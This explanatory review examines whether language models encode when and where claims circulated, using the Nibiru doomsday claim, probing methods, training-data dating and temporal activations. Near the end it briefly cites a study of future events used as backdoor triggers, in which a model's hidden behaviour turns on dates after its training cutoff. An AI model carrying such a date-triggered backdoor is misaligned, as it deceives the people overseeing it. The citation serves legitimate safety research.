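# Do language models represent when and where a claim was circulating?

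## What it means for a model to know where and when a claim circulated

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from vast collections of text, much of which consists of people making claims. Somebody made each claim at some time, on some site, among some group of people. These circumstances are the claim's *provenance*, which is separate from whether the claim is true. Researchers can ask whether a model retains any of this information, and how anyone could tell.

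The Nibiru cataclysm is a convenient example. In 1995 Nancy Lieder, a Wisconsin woman who says that extraterrestrials speak to her through an implant in her brain, founded a website called ZetaTalk, where she warned that a hidden planet would sweep past the Earth and bring disaster. She soon identified it with Nibiru, a planet that the writer Zecharia Sitchin said he had found in Sumerian texts, though Sitchin denied any connection with her prophecy. Lieder set the date at May 2003. When nothing happened, other groups tied the claim to 21 December 2012, the end of a cycle in the Maya calendar. After that day also passed, David Meade, a self-described numerologist, moved the event to 23 September 2017. In *Nibiru and Doomsday 2012*, the NASA astronomer David Morrison (2009) reported that Amazon listed more than 175 books about the 2012 doomsday. He also explained that the planet does not exist,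 because its gravity would already have disturbed the orbits of the inner planets.

### Four times and three kinds of place

A claim can have several dates attached to it. In June 2009, Morrison wrote that many websites had said in 2008 that Nibiru would be visible to the naked eye in spring 2009. Spring 2009 is the *subject date*, the time the claim is about. The *circulation date*, the period in which people were writing or repeating the claim, is 2008 for those websites. Morrison's page dates from 2009, and he repeats the claim there only to reject it.

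Two other times describe the model itself. The first is *learning order*, the point in training at which the model processed some information. Developers usually shuffle their training text, so a model may process a tabloid story from 2017 long before a ZetaTalk page from 1997. The second is the year that the model treats as the present in its answers. A model that answers as if it were 2011 will describe the 2012 catastrophe in the future tense, whether or not it has retained information about who was predicting it in 1999.

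Experiments on dates can easily confuse when a claim circulated with the date it is about, because the two agree in most text. In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) draw roughly this distinction between a document's creation time and its focus time. They tested State of the Union addresses and newspaper articles, and note that the two times coincide in both sets. A president speaking in 1994 talks mostly about 1994, so a method that puts such speeches in order could be using either date. The dates differ in Nibiru texts, where a post from 1997 is about 2003 and an article from 2020 may be about the panic of 2012.

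"Where" can also mean several things. It can mean a geographic location, such as Lieder's Wisconsin, or a publication, such as ZetaTalk, a British tabloid or NASA's website. It can also mean the *source community*, the group in which the claim circulated. For the Nibiru claim, this group began with people interested in alien contact and grew to include doomsday groups and believers in the Maya prophecy. A large forum hosts many communities and a community spreads over many sites, so identifying one doesn't identify the other. Finding the claim on a site also doesn't show that anyone there believed it. NASA's website contains nearly every element of the Nibiru story because Morrison had to restate each one before answering it.

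### How a probe works

A language model processes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Training repeats this over an enormous amount of text, each time adjusting the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that govern its computation, to make the actual next token a little more probable. This produces a *base model*, which developers usually train further to act as an assistant.

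As the model processes a passage, each layer computes a vector of numbers for every token, called an *activation*. In Meta's Llama-2 models, which researchers often study, each vector has between 4,096 and 8,192 numbers, depending on the size of the model. The model computes new activations for each passage using the same weights, so the weights could store provenance that appears in the activations only when a passage makes it relevant.

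None of these numbers carries a label such as "year". To look for one, researchers fit a *probe*, a simple formula that predicts a property of the text from the activations. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, did this for, among other things, New York Times headlines from 2010 to 2020. They ran each headline through Llama-2, saved the activations at its last token, and paired them with the date of publication. Suppose there are n headlines. Their activations form a matrix A with n rows and one column for each number in the vector, and their dates form a list Y. The probe is a set of coefficients W, one per column, chosen by ridge regression:

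Ŵ = argmin over W of ( ‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖² ) = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY

The first term penalises errors in the predicted dates. The second penalises large coefficients to limit overfitting to the training headlines. λ sets the strength of this second penalty. For a new headline with activation vector a, the predicted date is aŴ.

Researchers have to test the probe on headlines they didn't use to fit it, because a linear formula with 8,192 coefficients and no penalty can usually reproduce several thousand dates exactly, even if the dates are random. They commonly score the predictions on these held-out headlines by R², the share of the variation in the true dates that the predictions account for. A perfect probe scores 1, one that always guesses the average date scores about 0, and one that does worse than that scores below 0. For a categorical property, such as source community, the probe is a classifier,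 and the score may be how often it picks the right category.

### Decodable, used and reportable

Suppose such a probe correctly predicts the year in which people wrote Nibiru passages it was not trained on. The date is then *decodable* from the activations. But Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, points out that researchers train the model and the probe separately, so the probe's success doesn't show whether the model's own predictions depend on the property. Belinkov describes an experiment in which every training example had the same value of some linguistic property, so the property could not help a model with its task. Probes could still learn to predict it from the model's representations. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, also caution that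 the presence of information in a network supports only limited conclusions.

Showing that a model *uses* a date requires a causal intervention, which changes an activation partway through the computation and checks whether the output changes as predicted. Gurnee and Tegmark found a single neuron in the smallest Llama-2 model whose activity tracked the release dates of songs, films and books. They gave the model a line stating that a famous work "was written in 19", fixed the neuron's activation at a series of values, and recorded which decade the model predicted. Changing the neuron could change the prediction for each of the works they tried. For comparison, they did the same to nine other neurons in the layer.

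An experimenter can also delete the information and measure how the model's performance changes. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes work of this kind by Elazar and colleagues, who found that removing a highly decodable property can make little difference to performance. Even a successful intervention shows only that the model uses the information for the task tested. A model might use a date to complete the phrase "written in 19" but never use it to answer whether Nibiru exists. Editing activations can also change more than the experimenter intended, which is why the comparison neurons are needed.

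The remaining level is what the model can report. A chatbot may well give the right year if asked when people began predicting Nibiru's arrival, but it may have learned the year from a sentence about the history of the claim. Morrison's page contains such a sentence, and NASA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a later page, recounts the predicted date's move from May 2003 to 2012 in almost the same words. A model can learn this history as it learns the capital of France, without retaining anything about the dates of the ZetaTalk pages in its training text. A right answer would be stronger evidence that the model had retained such dates if the claim were obscure and nobody had written up its history. A wrong answer proves little in either case, because a date could be present in the activations and affect the model's predictions without appearing in an answer.

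Nobody appears to have taken one set of real claims through all three levels.

### When a probe reads something simpler

Decoding is the easiest level to test, but its results are easy to misread. In *Probe, Don't Prompt*, Poliakov and Shvai (2026) trained a probe to work out, from the wording of a question, which of 49 news sources held the evidence for its answer. The probe got the exact set of sources right for 90.9 percent of 2,556 questions. A program that only searched each question for the names of the outlets scored 88.0 percent, because the name usually appeared in the question. On the questions that had a source to find, the name search was slightly ahead, with 90.8 percent against 90.6. The probe always worked best on one of the first few layers, where activations are still close to the words themselves. It succeeded as a lightweight filter for a search system, which was its purpose,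 but its score is very weak evidence that a model represents where a text came from.

Nibiru passages are full of similar clues to their date. A mention of Comet ISON points to 2012 or 2013, when believers took that comet for the planet. "Planet Nine" points to 2016 or later. A probe could date such passages well by learning which topics go with which years. Feuerstein and colleagues list drifting topics, jargon and changes in grammar as possible explanations of their date signal. As a partial check, they masked explicit years, events and people's names.

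It is not obvious what should count as cheating here, because a model, like a historian, can only tell when a passage was written from the words in it. The controls are meant to test whether the activations hold only the separate associations of those words, or also combine many cues into something closer to a date that carries over to claims the probe wasn't trained on.

Holding out whole topics directly tests whether a probe carries over to new ones. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), a study of which tasks models favour, sorts its tasks into 14 topics, trains the probe on 13, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each topic. A study of provenance could train on passages about faked moon landings and vaccine scares, then test on Nibiru, where a table learned from the other topics would be of little help. Probes do sometimes fail tests like this.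 *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) finds that probes trained to estimate how well a language learner writes did well on familiar collections of essays but did not transfer to new collections, which covered different topics.

A text-only baseline measures how well the answer can be predicted without the model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) uses a strict version with two baselines. One always guesses the most common answer, and the other is a classifier that sees word counts and surface features of the prompt, such as its length and whether it contains a year. Only the margin by which the probe beats the stronger baseline counts as information from inside the model. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) uses static word vectors, which give each word one fixed vector based on the words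 that appear near it in text. Averaging the vectors of the words in a name, with no network to process them in context, accounted for roughly half of the variation in where places are and when historical figures died. Language models did better, but assuming a baseline of zero would also credit them with what the static vectors already predict.

A baseline can also be too strong. The study of preferences compares its probe with one fitted to the output of a separate text-embedding model. That model may itself have picked up some of the property in question, as the paper acknowledges, so equal performance by the two probes would be hard to interpret.

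Researchers also fit the same probe to the activations of an untrained network, which has random weights. Belinkov reports that even random features retain a significant amount of decodable information. This makes sense because a random network still turns different words into different vectors. The difference between the probe's scores on the trained and untrained networks measures what training contributed.

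Shuffled labels check the probe itself. Hewitt and Liang, whose method Belinkov describes, assign labels at random, so that a probe can succeed only by memorising them, and define

selectivity = score on the real labels − score on the random labels.

Linear probes tend to have high selectivity and more flexible probes low selectivity, which is a reason to prefer linear ones. Hewitt and Liang designed the control for properties of single words, and Belinkov notes that extending it to whole sentences is less straightforward. For provenance, one could assign each claim an arbitrary year and label every passage about it with that year. A probe that then predicted the arbitrary year for new passages about Nibiru would be identifying the topic and returning the year memorised for it. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to detect whether a model has already seen test questions in training,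 requires a shuffled-label control and the strongest classifier that can be built from surface differences. It also warns that when a linear probe finds nothing, this shows only that a linear formula can't read the property at that point in the network.

### Why a claim's history might matter

The Nibiru claim was widespread online before 2012. *Believers In Mysterious Planet Nibiru Await Earth's End*, an article on Space.com, reports an estimate that 2 million websites were discussing the collision. A model that judged claims by how often they appear would do badly on a topic like this.

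If most of those sites were repeating one another, and the chain leads back to a single website, then the 2 million pages are much closer to one independent source than to 2 million. That website had also given a date for the event, and the date passed without it. A person who knew this would discount the claim before looking at any astronomy, and a model that had the same information and used it when answering questions could do so too. This information would differ from the "truth directions" that some researchers look for in activations, along which true and false statements separate. Different training might also affect how well a model learns it, such as training on documents labeled with their source.

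Discounting claims by their source can fail, since disreputable sites are sometimes right and respectable ones sometimes wrong. A model also might not use what it knows about a source to discount claims. The cues that identify a passage as ZetaTalk give the model a reason to doubt it, but they are equally useful for writing more text like it.

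## Why predicting text rewards guessing its date and origin

The next word after "The passage of Nibiru in 2003" may well be "will" in a text written in 1997, but almost certainly isn't in one written in 2015. A program that predicts the next word will therefore make smaller errors if it can work out from the words so far what sort of text it is processing. This is true even if nobody labels the text with a date or source.

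### Averaging over possible sources

Let z stand for a possible source, meaning some combination of who is writing, where and when. A model has only the words so far to go on, so the best prediction available to it is a weighted average:

p(next | text) = Σ_z p(z | text) · p(next | text, z)

The left side is the probability of a particular next word, given the text so far. On the right, p(next | text, z) is the probability of that word if the source is z, and p(z | text) is the probability that z is the source. The sum runs over all the possible sources. Bayes' rule gives p(z | text):

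p(z | text) = p(z) · p(text | z) / Σ_y p(y) · p(text | y)

Here p(z) is source z's share of the training documents, p(text | z) is the probability that source z would produce the words so far, and y runs over the same sources as z.

Suppose a text comes from one of two equally common sources, a believer's newsgroup post from 1997 or an encyclopedia article from 2015. (The numbers in this example are invented.) Both are equally likely to contain "The passage of Nibiru in 2003", so each has a 50 percent chance of being the source. But suppose the article is nine times as likely as the post to contain "The predicted passage of Nibiru in 2003". With that wording, the probability of the post falls to 1/(1 + 9), or 10 percent, and the probability of the article rises to 90 percent. The table shows the effect on two possible next words, assuming that "predicted" changes nothing else.

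| Next word | If the source is the post | If it is the article | Prediction without "predicted" | Prediction with "predicted" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| will | 60% | 2% | 31% | 7.8% |
| did (as in "did not happen") | 1% | 40% | 20.5% | 36.1% |

If the next word is "did", the training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave that word. The penalty is 1.58 with the even split and 1.02 after the update. It would have been only slightly lower, at 0.92, for a model given the source. Seeing "did" also raises the probability of the article from 90 to 99.7 percent.

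In *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, Cagnetta and Christensen (2026) worked out the general case for an artificial corpus. Each document has one of D topics, and each topic is a fixed set of word probabilities. The topic corresponds to z. The weighted average of the topics' predictions has the lowest possible average loss. They split this loss into the loss of an oracle that observes the topic and the extra loss from not knowing it. The extra loss shrinks exponentially as the document goes on, and the number of words needed to identify the topic grows only with the logarithm of D. Increasing the number of possible topics from a thousand to a million roughly doubles the number of words needed.

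They also describe a predictor that stores no topics. It counts the words in the current document and gives each word the probability (c + 1)/(t + K), where c is how often the word has appeared, t is the number of words so far and K is the size of the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 64, a word that has appeared three times in the first 20 gets 4/84, or about 5 percent, up from 1.6 percent at the start. Because this predictor adapts to each document, it can look as if it has recognised the source.

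Cagnetta and Christensen trained small transformers, the type of network used in current language models, on such corpora. With 32 topics the networks behaved like the weighted average, and with 8,192 they behaved like the word counter. Given more text, networks that began by behaving like the word counter later learned the topics, once the training words outnumbered the roughly D × K numbers that specify the topics. Web text is far messier, but if something similar holds there, a model is more likely to have stored the writing habits of an enormous forum than those of a small Nibiru newsgroup, whose posts it could still continue convincingly by imitating the preceding words.

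### Inferring the author behind a text

The idea that predicting text involves inferring something hidden behind it is several years old. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, argued that a model must infer a "concept" shared by a whole document to continue it coherently. They used this to explain how models pick up a task from a few examples in a prompt. *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023) gives the same weighted average for large language models and places the inference in the activations.

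*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) applied the idea to authors. In a toy experiment, Andreas generated an "incoherent encyclopedia" of 10,000 documents, each a list of ten propositions by a single author. Some authors believed the propositions in set A, some believed those in set B, and some believed both. Andreas trained a small network on the documents without author labels. A linear probe on the activation at the fifth token then identified the author's type for 98 percent of new documents. Setting the network's initial activation to the average from A-type documents made it produce A-type text 89 percent of the time.

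If A and B have nothing in common and each token is one proposition, anyone could match the 98 percent by checking which set the first five tokens came from. About 2 percent of documents would remain ambiguous, because an author who believes everything will sometimes list five A propositions in a row. The intervention is better evidence than the 98 percent, since it shows that the network's output depends on the activation.

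For real text, Andreas cites a network that Radford and colleagues trained on 82 million Amazon reviews. The activation of a single neuron predicted whether a review was positive or negative with 92 percent accuracy, and fixing its value controlled the sentiment of the reviews the network generated. Andreas also discusses prompts that make answers more or less truthful by describing who is answering. These experiments concern what an author believes, feels or wants, and none of them tests dates. Andreas extends the argument to dates by remarking that people write web text "at a particular moment in time", but also cautions that the experiments cover only narrow aspects of an author's state of mind.

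### The source of a text and the history of a claim

The formula rewards a model for identifying the source of the text it is processing. When somebody types "Is Nibiru going to hit the Earth?" into a chatbot today, a good predictor should infer that the writer is a present-day user, not Lieder, even though her website is part of the claim's history.

The same formula can apply to a bare claim. Given only the words "Nibiru will hit the Earth", p(z | text) is the probability that source z wrote them, and a model can't compute this without having stored something about who makes the claim. Training therefore gives the model some incentive to record a claim's provenance, but only where doing so improves its prediction of later words. If two communities state a claim in the same words and continue in the same way, telling them apart doesn't improve prediction. If they continue differently, the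 style of the surrounding text will often identify the community without the claim.

A model might also store the information in a form it can use in only one direction, from source to content. To continue a ZetaTalk page, it needs to have learned that such pages mention Nibiru. Inferring ZetaTalk from a mention of Nibiru is a different computation, and training on complete ZetaTalk pages may give the model little practice at it.

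### What happens to dates and web addresses

Much of the text used to train language models comes from Common Crawl, an open archive of web pages that an automated program downloads in repeated rounds. The archive keeps each page's address and download time. Standard training leaves the addresses out, so it presents a joke about Apple's chief executive and a biography of him as the same kind of document. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) tested adding the addresses back in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, and note that they are readily available in many training corpora.

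Cleaning can remove more. C4, a widely used corpus, consists of filtered text from the April 2019 round of Common Crawl. According to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021), the filters discard every line that has fewer than three words or doesn't end in a punctuation mark such as a full stop. This would remove a newsgroup header like "Date: 12 May 1997" and most bylines. FineWeb, a later corpus, leaves out the punctuation rule, as *GneissWeb* (2025) explains, so these lines are more likely to survive there.

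Researchers who want to restore the dates can't simply use the time of download. Fedorova, Kutuzov and Umarova (2026) used it in *DHPLT* to sort web pages in 41 languages into three periods between 2011 and 2024, but they explain that it gives only the latest date a page could have been written. A page downloaded in 2024 may date from 2001. The date printed on a page isn't enough either, since the page can contain older text. Web servers sometimes report when a page last changed, but *Improved methodology for longitudinal Web analytics using Common Crawl* (2024) finds this information in only about 17 percent of responses. Stated publication times can be unreliable even for news articles. In *ReGKG-2025* (2026), which reconstructs a few weeks missing from a news database, 2.9 percent of the records have an archived copy older than the article's stated publication time.

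Dodge and colleagues estimated the age of C4's pages from the date the Internet Archive, a separate collection of saved pages, first indexed each address. In a sample of a million addresses, 92 percent dated from 2011 to 2019, with a long tail of pages 10 to 20 years older than the corpus. However, the Internet Archive had indexed only about 65 percent of C4's addresses, sometimes many months after the page appeared. Dodge and colleagues also estimated where pages came from, using the location of the computers that host them, and placed 51.3 percent in the United States. This method counts a page written by someone in Britain as American if it is hosted on an American server.

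Repeated copies complicate the record further. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) reports that Common Crawl often returns to pages that have not changed, so successive rounds overlap heavily. Developers remove duplicates, but their methods differ. FineWeb's developers removed near-identical documents within each round separately, which can leave copies of one page from several rounds. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the developers of Olmo 3, an open language model, kept only the most recently downloaded document from each group of near-identical ones, even when the copies were on different websites. If ten doomsday sites had copied a ZetaTalk page from 1997, this rule would keep one copy, with the address and download date of whichever site the crawler had visited last. That would remove the original source and the evidence that ten other sites had repeated it.

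### Why a model's knowledge can be older than its stated cutoff

Developers usually publish a cutoff date for a model's training data. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, compared these dates with the *effective cutoff*, which they define separately for each resource, such as Wikipedia, as the date of the version that most closely matches the model. They collected 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles in monthly versions from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured each model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of every version:

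perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σ_i ln p(token_i | earlier tokens) )

Here n is the number of tokens. Perplexity is low when the model gives high probabilities to the words that actually appear. For each month, the highest and lowest 2.5 percent of scores were discarded and the rest were averaged. The month with the lowest average is the effective cutoff.

Three models trained on the Pile, which includes a March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times over, had their lowest perplexity on Wikipedia versions from about that date. RedPajama was trained on data that included a March 2023 copy, but its perplexity was lowest on versions from mid-2019. To find out why, Cheng and colleagues searched the training data for documents resembling the Wikipedia articles and matched each one to the closest monthly version. More than 80 percent of those in RedPajama's data matched versions from before 2023.

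Cheng and colleagues give two causes. New rounds of Common Crawl contain a great deal of old text, and the developers' methods for removing duplicates miss many copies, including some that differ only in spacing. A comparison between two versions of the Pythia model supports this account. One was trained on the original Pile and the other on a deduplicated Pile without the extra copies of Wikipedia. The second had an earlier effective cutoff because older copies from the web made up a larger share of its data.

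FalconRW's developers excluded every wikipedia.org page from the model's training data. Its perplexity still had a clear low point at around January 2020, because other websites had copied Wikipedia's articles. This matters for questions about place because excluding a website by its address doesn't remove copies of its text on other sites.

van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, who estimate a model's current year from its verb tenses, later checked the perplexity method on 13 base models. Its dates differed from the end of the training data by 2.71 years on average, and by three to five years for several newer models. For OLMo2-7B, whose data ran to December 2023, the method gave September 2018. This makes it a poor way to find the end of a model's training data, but Cheng and colleagues were measuring which versions of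 a resource a model fits best. A large gap is to be expected where old copies outnumber new ones.

Their method shows that a model's weights retain a trace of when its training text was current, at least for articles that people keep rewriting. The trace appears only in averages over many documents, and the curves were already becoming unreliable with 50 articles per month. It also reflects how well a model fits the wording of each version, and a model could fit the 2019 wording best without representing the year 2019 in its activations.

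### What debunking does to the record

Many of the later texts about a false claim are refutations, written in other years and by other communities. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a corpus contains 100 posts from before May 2003 predicting Nibiru's arrival that month, and 300 later articles that mention the prediction only to say that it failed. Only a quarter of the texts that mention the prediction assert it. A model that had learned only when and where people mention the prediction would date its circulation too late and place some of it on NASA's website. Anyone testing whether models know when a claim circulated would have to decide whether refutations count as circulation, and label the passages accordingly.

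A refutation that quotes the claim also has two sources. When a journalist in 2017 quotes David Meade's prediction, the words inside the quotation marks follow Meade's habits and the words after them follow the journalist's. A good predictor has to keep track of both, so z would need to describe the person quoted as well as the person writing. Sceptical articles often name the believer and give the year just before the quotation, which is a reason to expect models to learn something about who makes which claims.

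The model gets that benefit only if it processes the quotation together with its introduction. Developers cut training text into pieces of a fixed length, and a piece can begin in the middle of a document. Gao and colleagues arranged their data to avoid this. Without such an arrangement, a piece of Morrison's NASA page could begin with his restatement of the Nibiru story, in a scientist's prose and with no sign yet that he rejects it.

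Refutations can also preserve what the original source has deleted. Before Comet Hale–Bopp passed the Sun in 1997, Lieder announced on ZetaTalk that the comet did not exist. It became one of the brightest of the century, and she removed the announcement's opening sentences from her site. A model trained on a later crawl of ZetaTalk could learn those sentences only from older copies or from people who quoted them, many of whom did so to show that she was wrong.

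## Dates in a model's activations

Most of the dates that researchers have found in language models' activations are subject dates. They are the years when people died, bands released songs or presidents held office. A model could learn all of them without retaining anything about when people wrote the texts that mention them. Other experiments have found the year that a model treats as the present, and a few come close to finding the date of writing. None of these experiments measures learning order, which researchers study in models whose training they control.

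### Names and their dates

Besides the dates of headlines, Gurnee and Tegmark probed Llama-2 for the death years of 37,539 historical figures who died between 1000 BC and AD 2000, and for the release dates of 31,321 songs, films and books from 1950 onward. A name like "Cleopatra" contains no date, so the probe could succeed only if the model had learned something in training that is associated with the right period. The table gives the probes' R² on names and headlines they were not fitted to, for models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights.

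| Model | Year of death | Release date of a work | Publication date of a headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.785 | 0.788 | 0.564 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.804 | 0.806 | 0.645 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.835 | 0.885 | 0.746 |

The scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off, whereas Poliakov and Shvai's news-source probe worked best near the input. Nonlinear probes did no better than linear ones overall. Asking the model for the date before giving it the name made almost no difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores.

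A probe could get such scores without any timeline in the model. If the activations contain a separate yes-or-no signal for each century, the probe can multiply each signal by the right year and add the results. The order of the centuries then comes entirely from the labels used to fit the probe. To check this, Gurnee and Tegmark left out whole centuries of figures, decades of works or years of headlines when fitting the probe, then tested it on the missing block. Their error measure is the share of other items that the probe placed closer to an item's true date than the item itself. Random guessing scores 0.5, and lower is better. For the largest model, leaving out the block raised the error only from 0.115 to 0.119 for figures and from 0.182 to 0.200 for headlines. They acknowledge that yes-or-no signals for periods that cross the boundaries of centuries or decades could still explain the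 result.

Barenholtz found that the probes for historical figures mostly sort people into centuries. A person's century alone accounts for 99.6 percent of the variation in death years, because the dates span almost 3,000 years. Within a century, the predictions from Llama-2 7B had a correlation of just 0.12 with the true dates, and half of all its predictions were wrong by more than 95 years. When Barenholtz left out a fifth of the figures at a time, in blocks of consecutive death years, R² fell from 0.78 to 0.19. This result is probably harsher than Gurnee and Tegmark's because the missing blocks were larger and the score depended on the predicted years themselves.

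Barenholtz then tried fixed vectors for Wikipedia articles, fitted both to the words around links to each article and to the article's links with other articles. No network processes the person's name. For people who have such a vector, the vectors scored an R² of 0.80, against 0.82 for Llama-2 7B, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The vectors have an advantage, though, because each is already tied to the right person.

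It may seem odd that word associations could produce a timeline. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, worked out how this happens for words that name years. Let P_i be the frequency of word i, P_ij the frequency with which words i and j appear near each other, and x_i the year that word i names. How much more often two years appear together than chance would predict depends mainly on the gap between them:

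ln( P_ij / (P_i · P_j) ) ≈ exp( −|x_i − x_j| / σ )

Here σ sets how quickly the association fades. "1912" appears with "1914" much more often than with "1980". Word-vector methods compress a table of these associations into a few hundred numbers per word. Karkada and colleagues proved that for a table of this form, each of the main numbers traces a wave along the timeline. The first wave is slow and separates early years from late ones, while later waves are faster and separate years that are close together. A linear probe can recover the year by adding up the waves, and it gets more precise with each wave it includes. Large language models' activations for year words follow the same curves.

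They also removed every sentence in which two months appear together, and found that word vectors still arranged the months in a circle. They argue that the circle remains because many other words also vary with the time of year. If the same is true of years, masking a few telltale names in a Nibiru post may do little to hide its date. But two years that appear in the same sentence usually belong to the same period of history, whenever the writer lived, so a timeline derived from such associations is one of subject dates.

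### Facts that were true only in certain years

A model that is asked who was president of South Korea in 2004 has to combine the country with the year. Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Does Time Have Its Place?*, looked for the parts of a network that do this. They concentrated on *attention heads*, components within each layer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. For each connection e in the network, they estimated how much its removal lowers the log-probability of the right answer for a given year:

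S(e, year) = ln p(answer | subject, relation, year) − ln p without e(answer | subject, relation, year)

Park and colleagues kept the connections with high scores and compared the resulting subnetworks for dated facts, such as presidents, chief executives and footballers' teams, with those for undated facts, such as the colour of the inside of a fruit. A few attention heads, which they call temporal heads, appeared in almost all of the subnetworks for dated facts and in none of those for undated facts.

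They then set the output of these heads to zero. The average probability of the right answer to dated questions fell from 29.7 to 25.6 percent in Llama-2 7B, and from 35.4 to 26.0 percent in the smaller Phi-3-mini. On undated facts, it changed by less than one percentage point in each model. The heads therefore help specifically with dated facts, though the models kept most of their ability without them. The heads also responded, more weakly, when the prompt replaced "In 2004" with "In the year the Summer Olympics were held in Athens", so they are not just detecting digits. In one case, adding a head's activation from prompts where the model did well corrected its answer from Vladimir Putin to Dmitry Medvedev.

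All of this concerns the year a question is about. Ammar Khodja, Béchet and colleagues (2025), in *Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, tested how reliably models connect facts with such years. They didn't look at activations, only at the probabilities of answers. Their dataset, TimeStress, has 2,003 well-known facts that held for a limited period, such as Beirut's belonging to the Ottoman Empire from 1520 to 1918. For each fact they compared dates inside and outside the period, and counted a success when

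p(answer | question, right date) > p(answer | question, wrong date)

The best five of 18 models succeeded in 72 to 83 percent of these comparisons. The best model got every comparison right for only 6 percent of the facts, though this is a severe standard, since each fact came with 11 right and 74 wrong dates on average. For facts on which a model got at least 95 percent of its comparisons right, Ammar Khodja and colleagues measured how far the wrong dates it preferred were from the middle of the true period. In 28 percent of cases the distance was greater than the length of the period, and in 9 percent it was at least three times as long. Somebody who knows roughly when the Soviet Union existed might hesitate over 1921, but not over 1789. Adding a month or a day to the question also led models to fail on facts they had got completely right with years alone.

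They also found that models gave unusually high probabilities to answers in the years when a fact began or ended. They suggest this is because texts mention these years together with the fact more often, as articles about a president mention the election. If so, a model's information about when something was true partly reflects when people found it worth writing about.

A claim's circulation can be written as a dated fact of this kind. One could ask a model which year ZetaTalk was giving in 1999 for Nibiru's arrival, then change the date in the question and compare the probabilities the model assigns to "2003". Results on TimeStress, which covers only popular facts, suggest that models would often get this wrong. Even a right answer could come from a later account of the claim.

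### The year a model treats as the present

van Adrichem and colleagues found a way to read a model's present year from its grammar. They gave a model the words "In 1960 there", and then the same words with other years, and recorded which verb it predicted next. They grouped "was" and "were" as past, and "is", "are" and "will" as present or future. The model's current year is the first one for which

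p(was or were) < p(is, are or will)

For OLMo2-7B, whose training data ran to December 2023, this gave 2024. Across 13 base models, the average difference from the end of the training data was 0.85 years, compared with 2.71 for the perplexity method of Cheng and colleagues. When van Adrichem and colleagues counted years and verbs in samples of the training text, the balance shifted from past to future tense at about the same year as in the model. This makes sense because a writer in 2015 refers to 2020 in the future tense, while a writer in 2022 uses the past. The model's present year therefore comes from the writing dates of all its training text combined, so it can't be used to determine when a particular claim circulated.

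They also located the information in OLMo2-7B's activations by intervention. They searched for a single direction in activation space that controls whether the model treats a year as past or future. If a 1960 prompt's activation along this direction is replaced with a 2040 prompt's, the model should continue the 1960 prompt as if it were about the future. They found a direction that reliably does this at the last token of the year, from layer 4 to layer 22. The method found none in a network with random weights, and randomly chosen directions in the trained model did not work. However, swapping in activations from four-digit numbers that were not years still worked more than 90 percent of the time in early layers. The direction represents whether a number, taken as a year, belongs in the past.

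The year a model states when asked is largely separate from the year its verb tenses reflect. Before assistant training, OLMo2-1B gave widely different years depending on the wording of the request. Afterwards it answered 2023 for every wording, and when van Adrichem and colleagues shifted all the years in the assistant training data, the stated year shifted accordingly. They then fine-tuned a version of the model with a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, that named the current year. When tested with every year from 1900 to 2250, the model stated the right year 94.6 percent of the time, but its verb tenses changed to match in only 1.7 percent of cases. The gap varies in other models. Qwen3.5-27B and the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B both stated the right year every time, but the larger model shifted its tenses for 53.3 percent of the years and the smaller one for under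 1 percent.

Telling a chatbot that it is 1999 may not recover the opinions of that year. The chatbot may repeat the year but still treat May 2003 as long past. Researchers who want a model whose present is an earlier date can instead train one only on text from before that date.

In earlier work, *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, Price, Panickssery and colleagues (2024) trained probes to separate headlines about events before a model's training cutoff from headlines about later ones, and reported about 90 percent accuracy. That task doesn't require the model to distinguish 1997 from 2012, because both years come before any recent model's cutoff.

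### Headlines, speeches and daily news

The publication date of a headline is the closest to a circulation date of all the dates Gurnee and Tegmark predicted, because it records when a newspaper presented those words to its readers. They used 28,389 New York Times headlines from 2010 to 2020. The largest model's R² was 0.746, which corresponds to a typical error of about 1.6 years if the headlines are spread evenly over those eleven years. Always guessing the middle of the period would give a typical error of about 3.2 years. The probe was also more accurate when it used activations from a full stop added after the headline rather than from the last word, perhaps because the model gathers information about a sentence at its end.

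Gurnee and Tegmark wanted headlines about events with a definite date, so they kept articles from the first ten pages of the print edition, from the foreign, national, politics, Washington and obituary desks, and dropped headlines with a question mark. One of their examples is "Pilgrims, Fewer and Socially Distanced, Arrive in Mecca for Annual Hajj", whose subject date and publication date are practically the same day. A model could date the headline by associating social distancing with 2020, and it might have learned that association from articles written in 2022. The filter will also have removed many of the headlines that could be used to distinguish the two dates, such as one for a 2019 feature on the fiftieth anniversary of the 1969 Moon landing.

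Nobody seems to have run Barenholtz's comparison with fixed word vectors on these headlines. It would be worth doing, because a fixed vector for "distanced" might well be enough to predict 2020 without a network.

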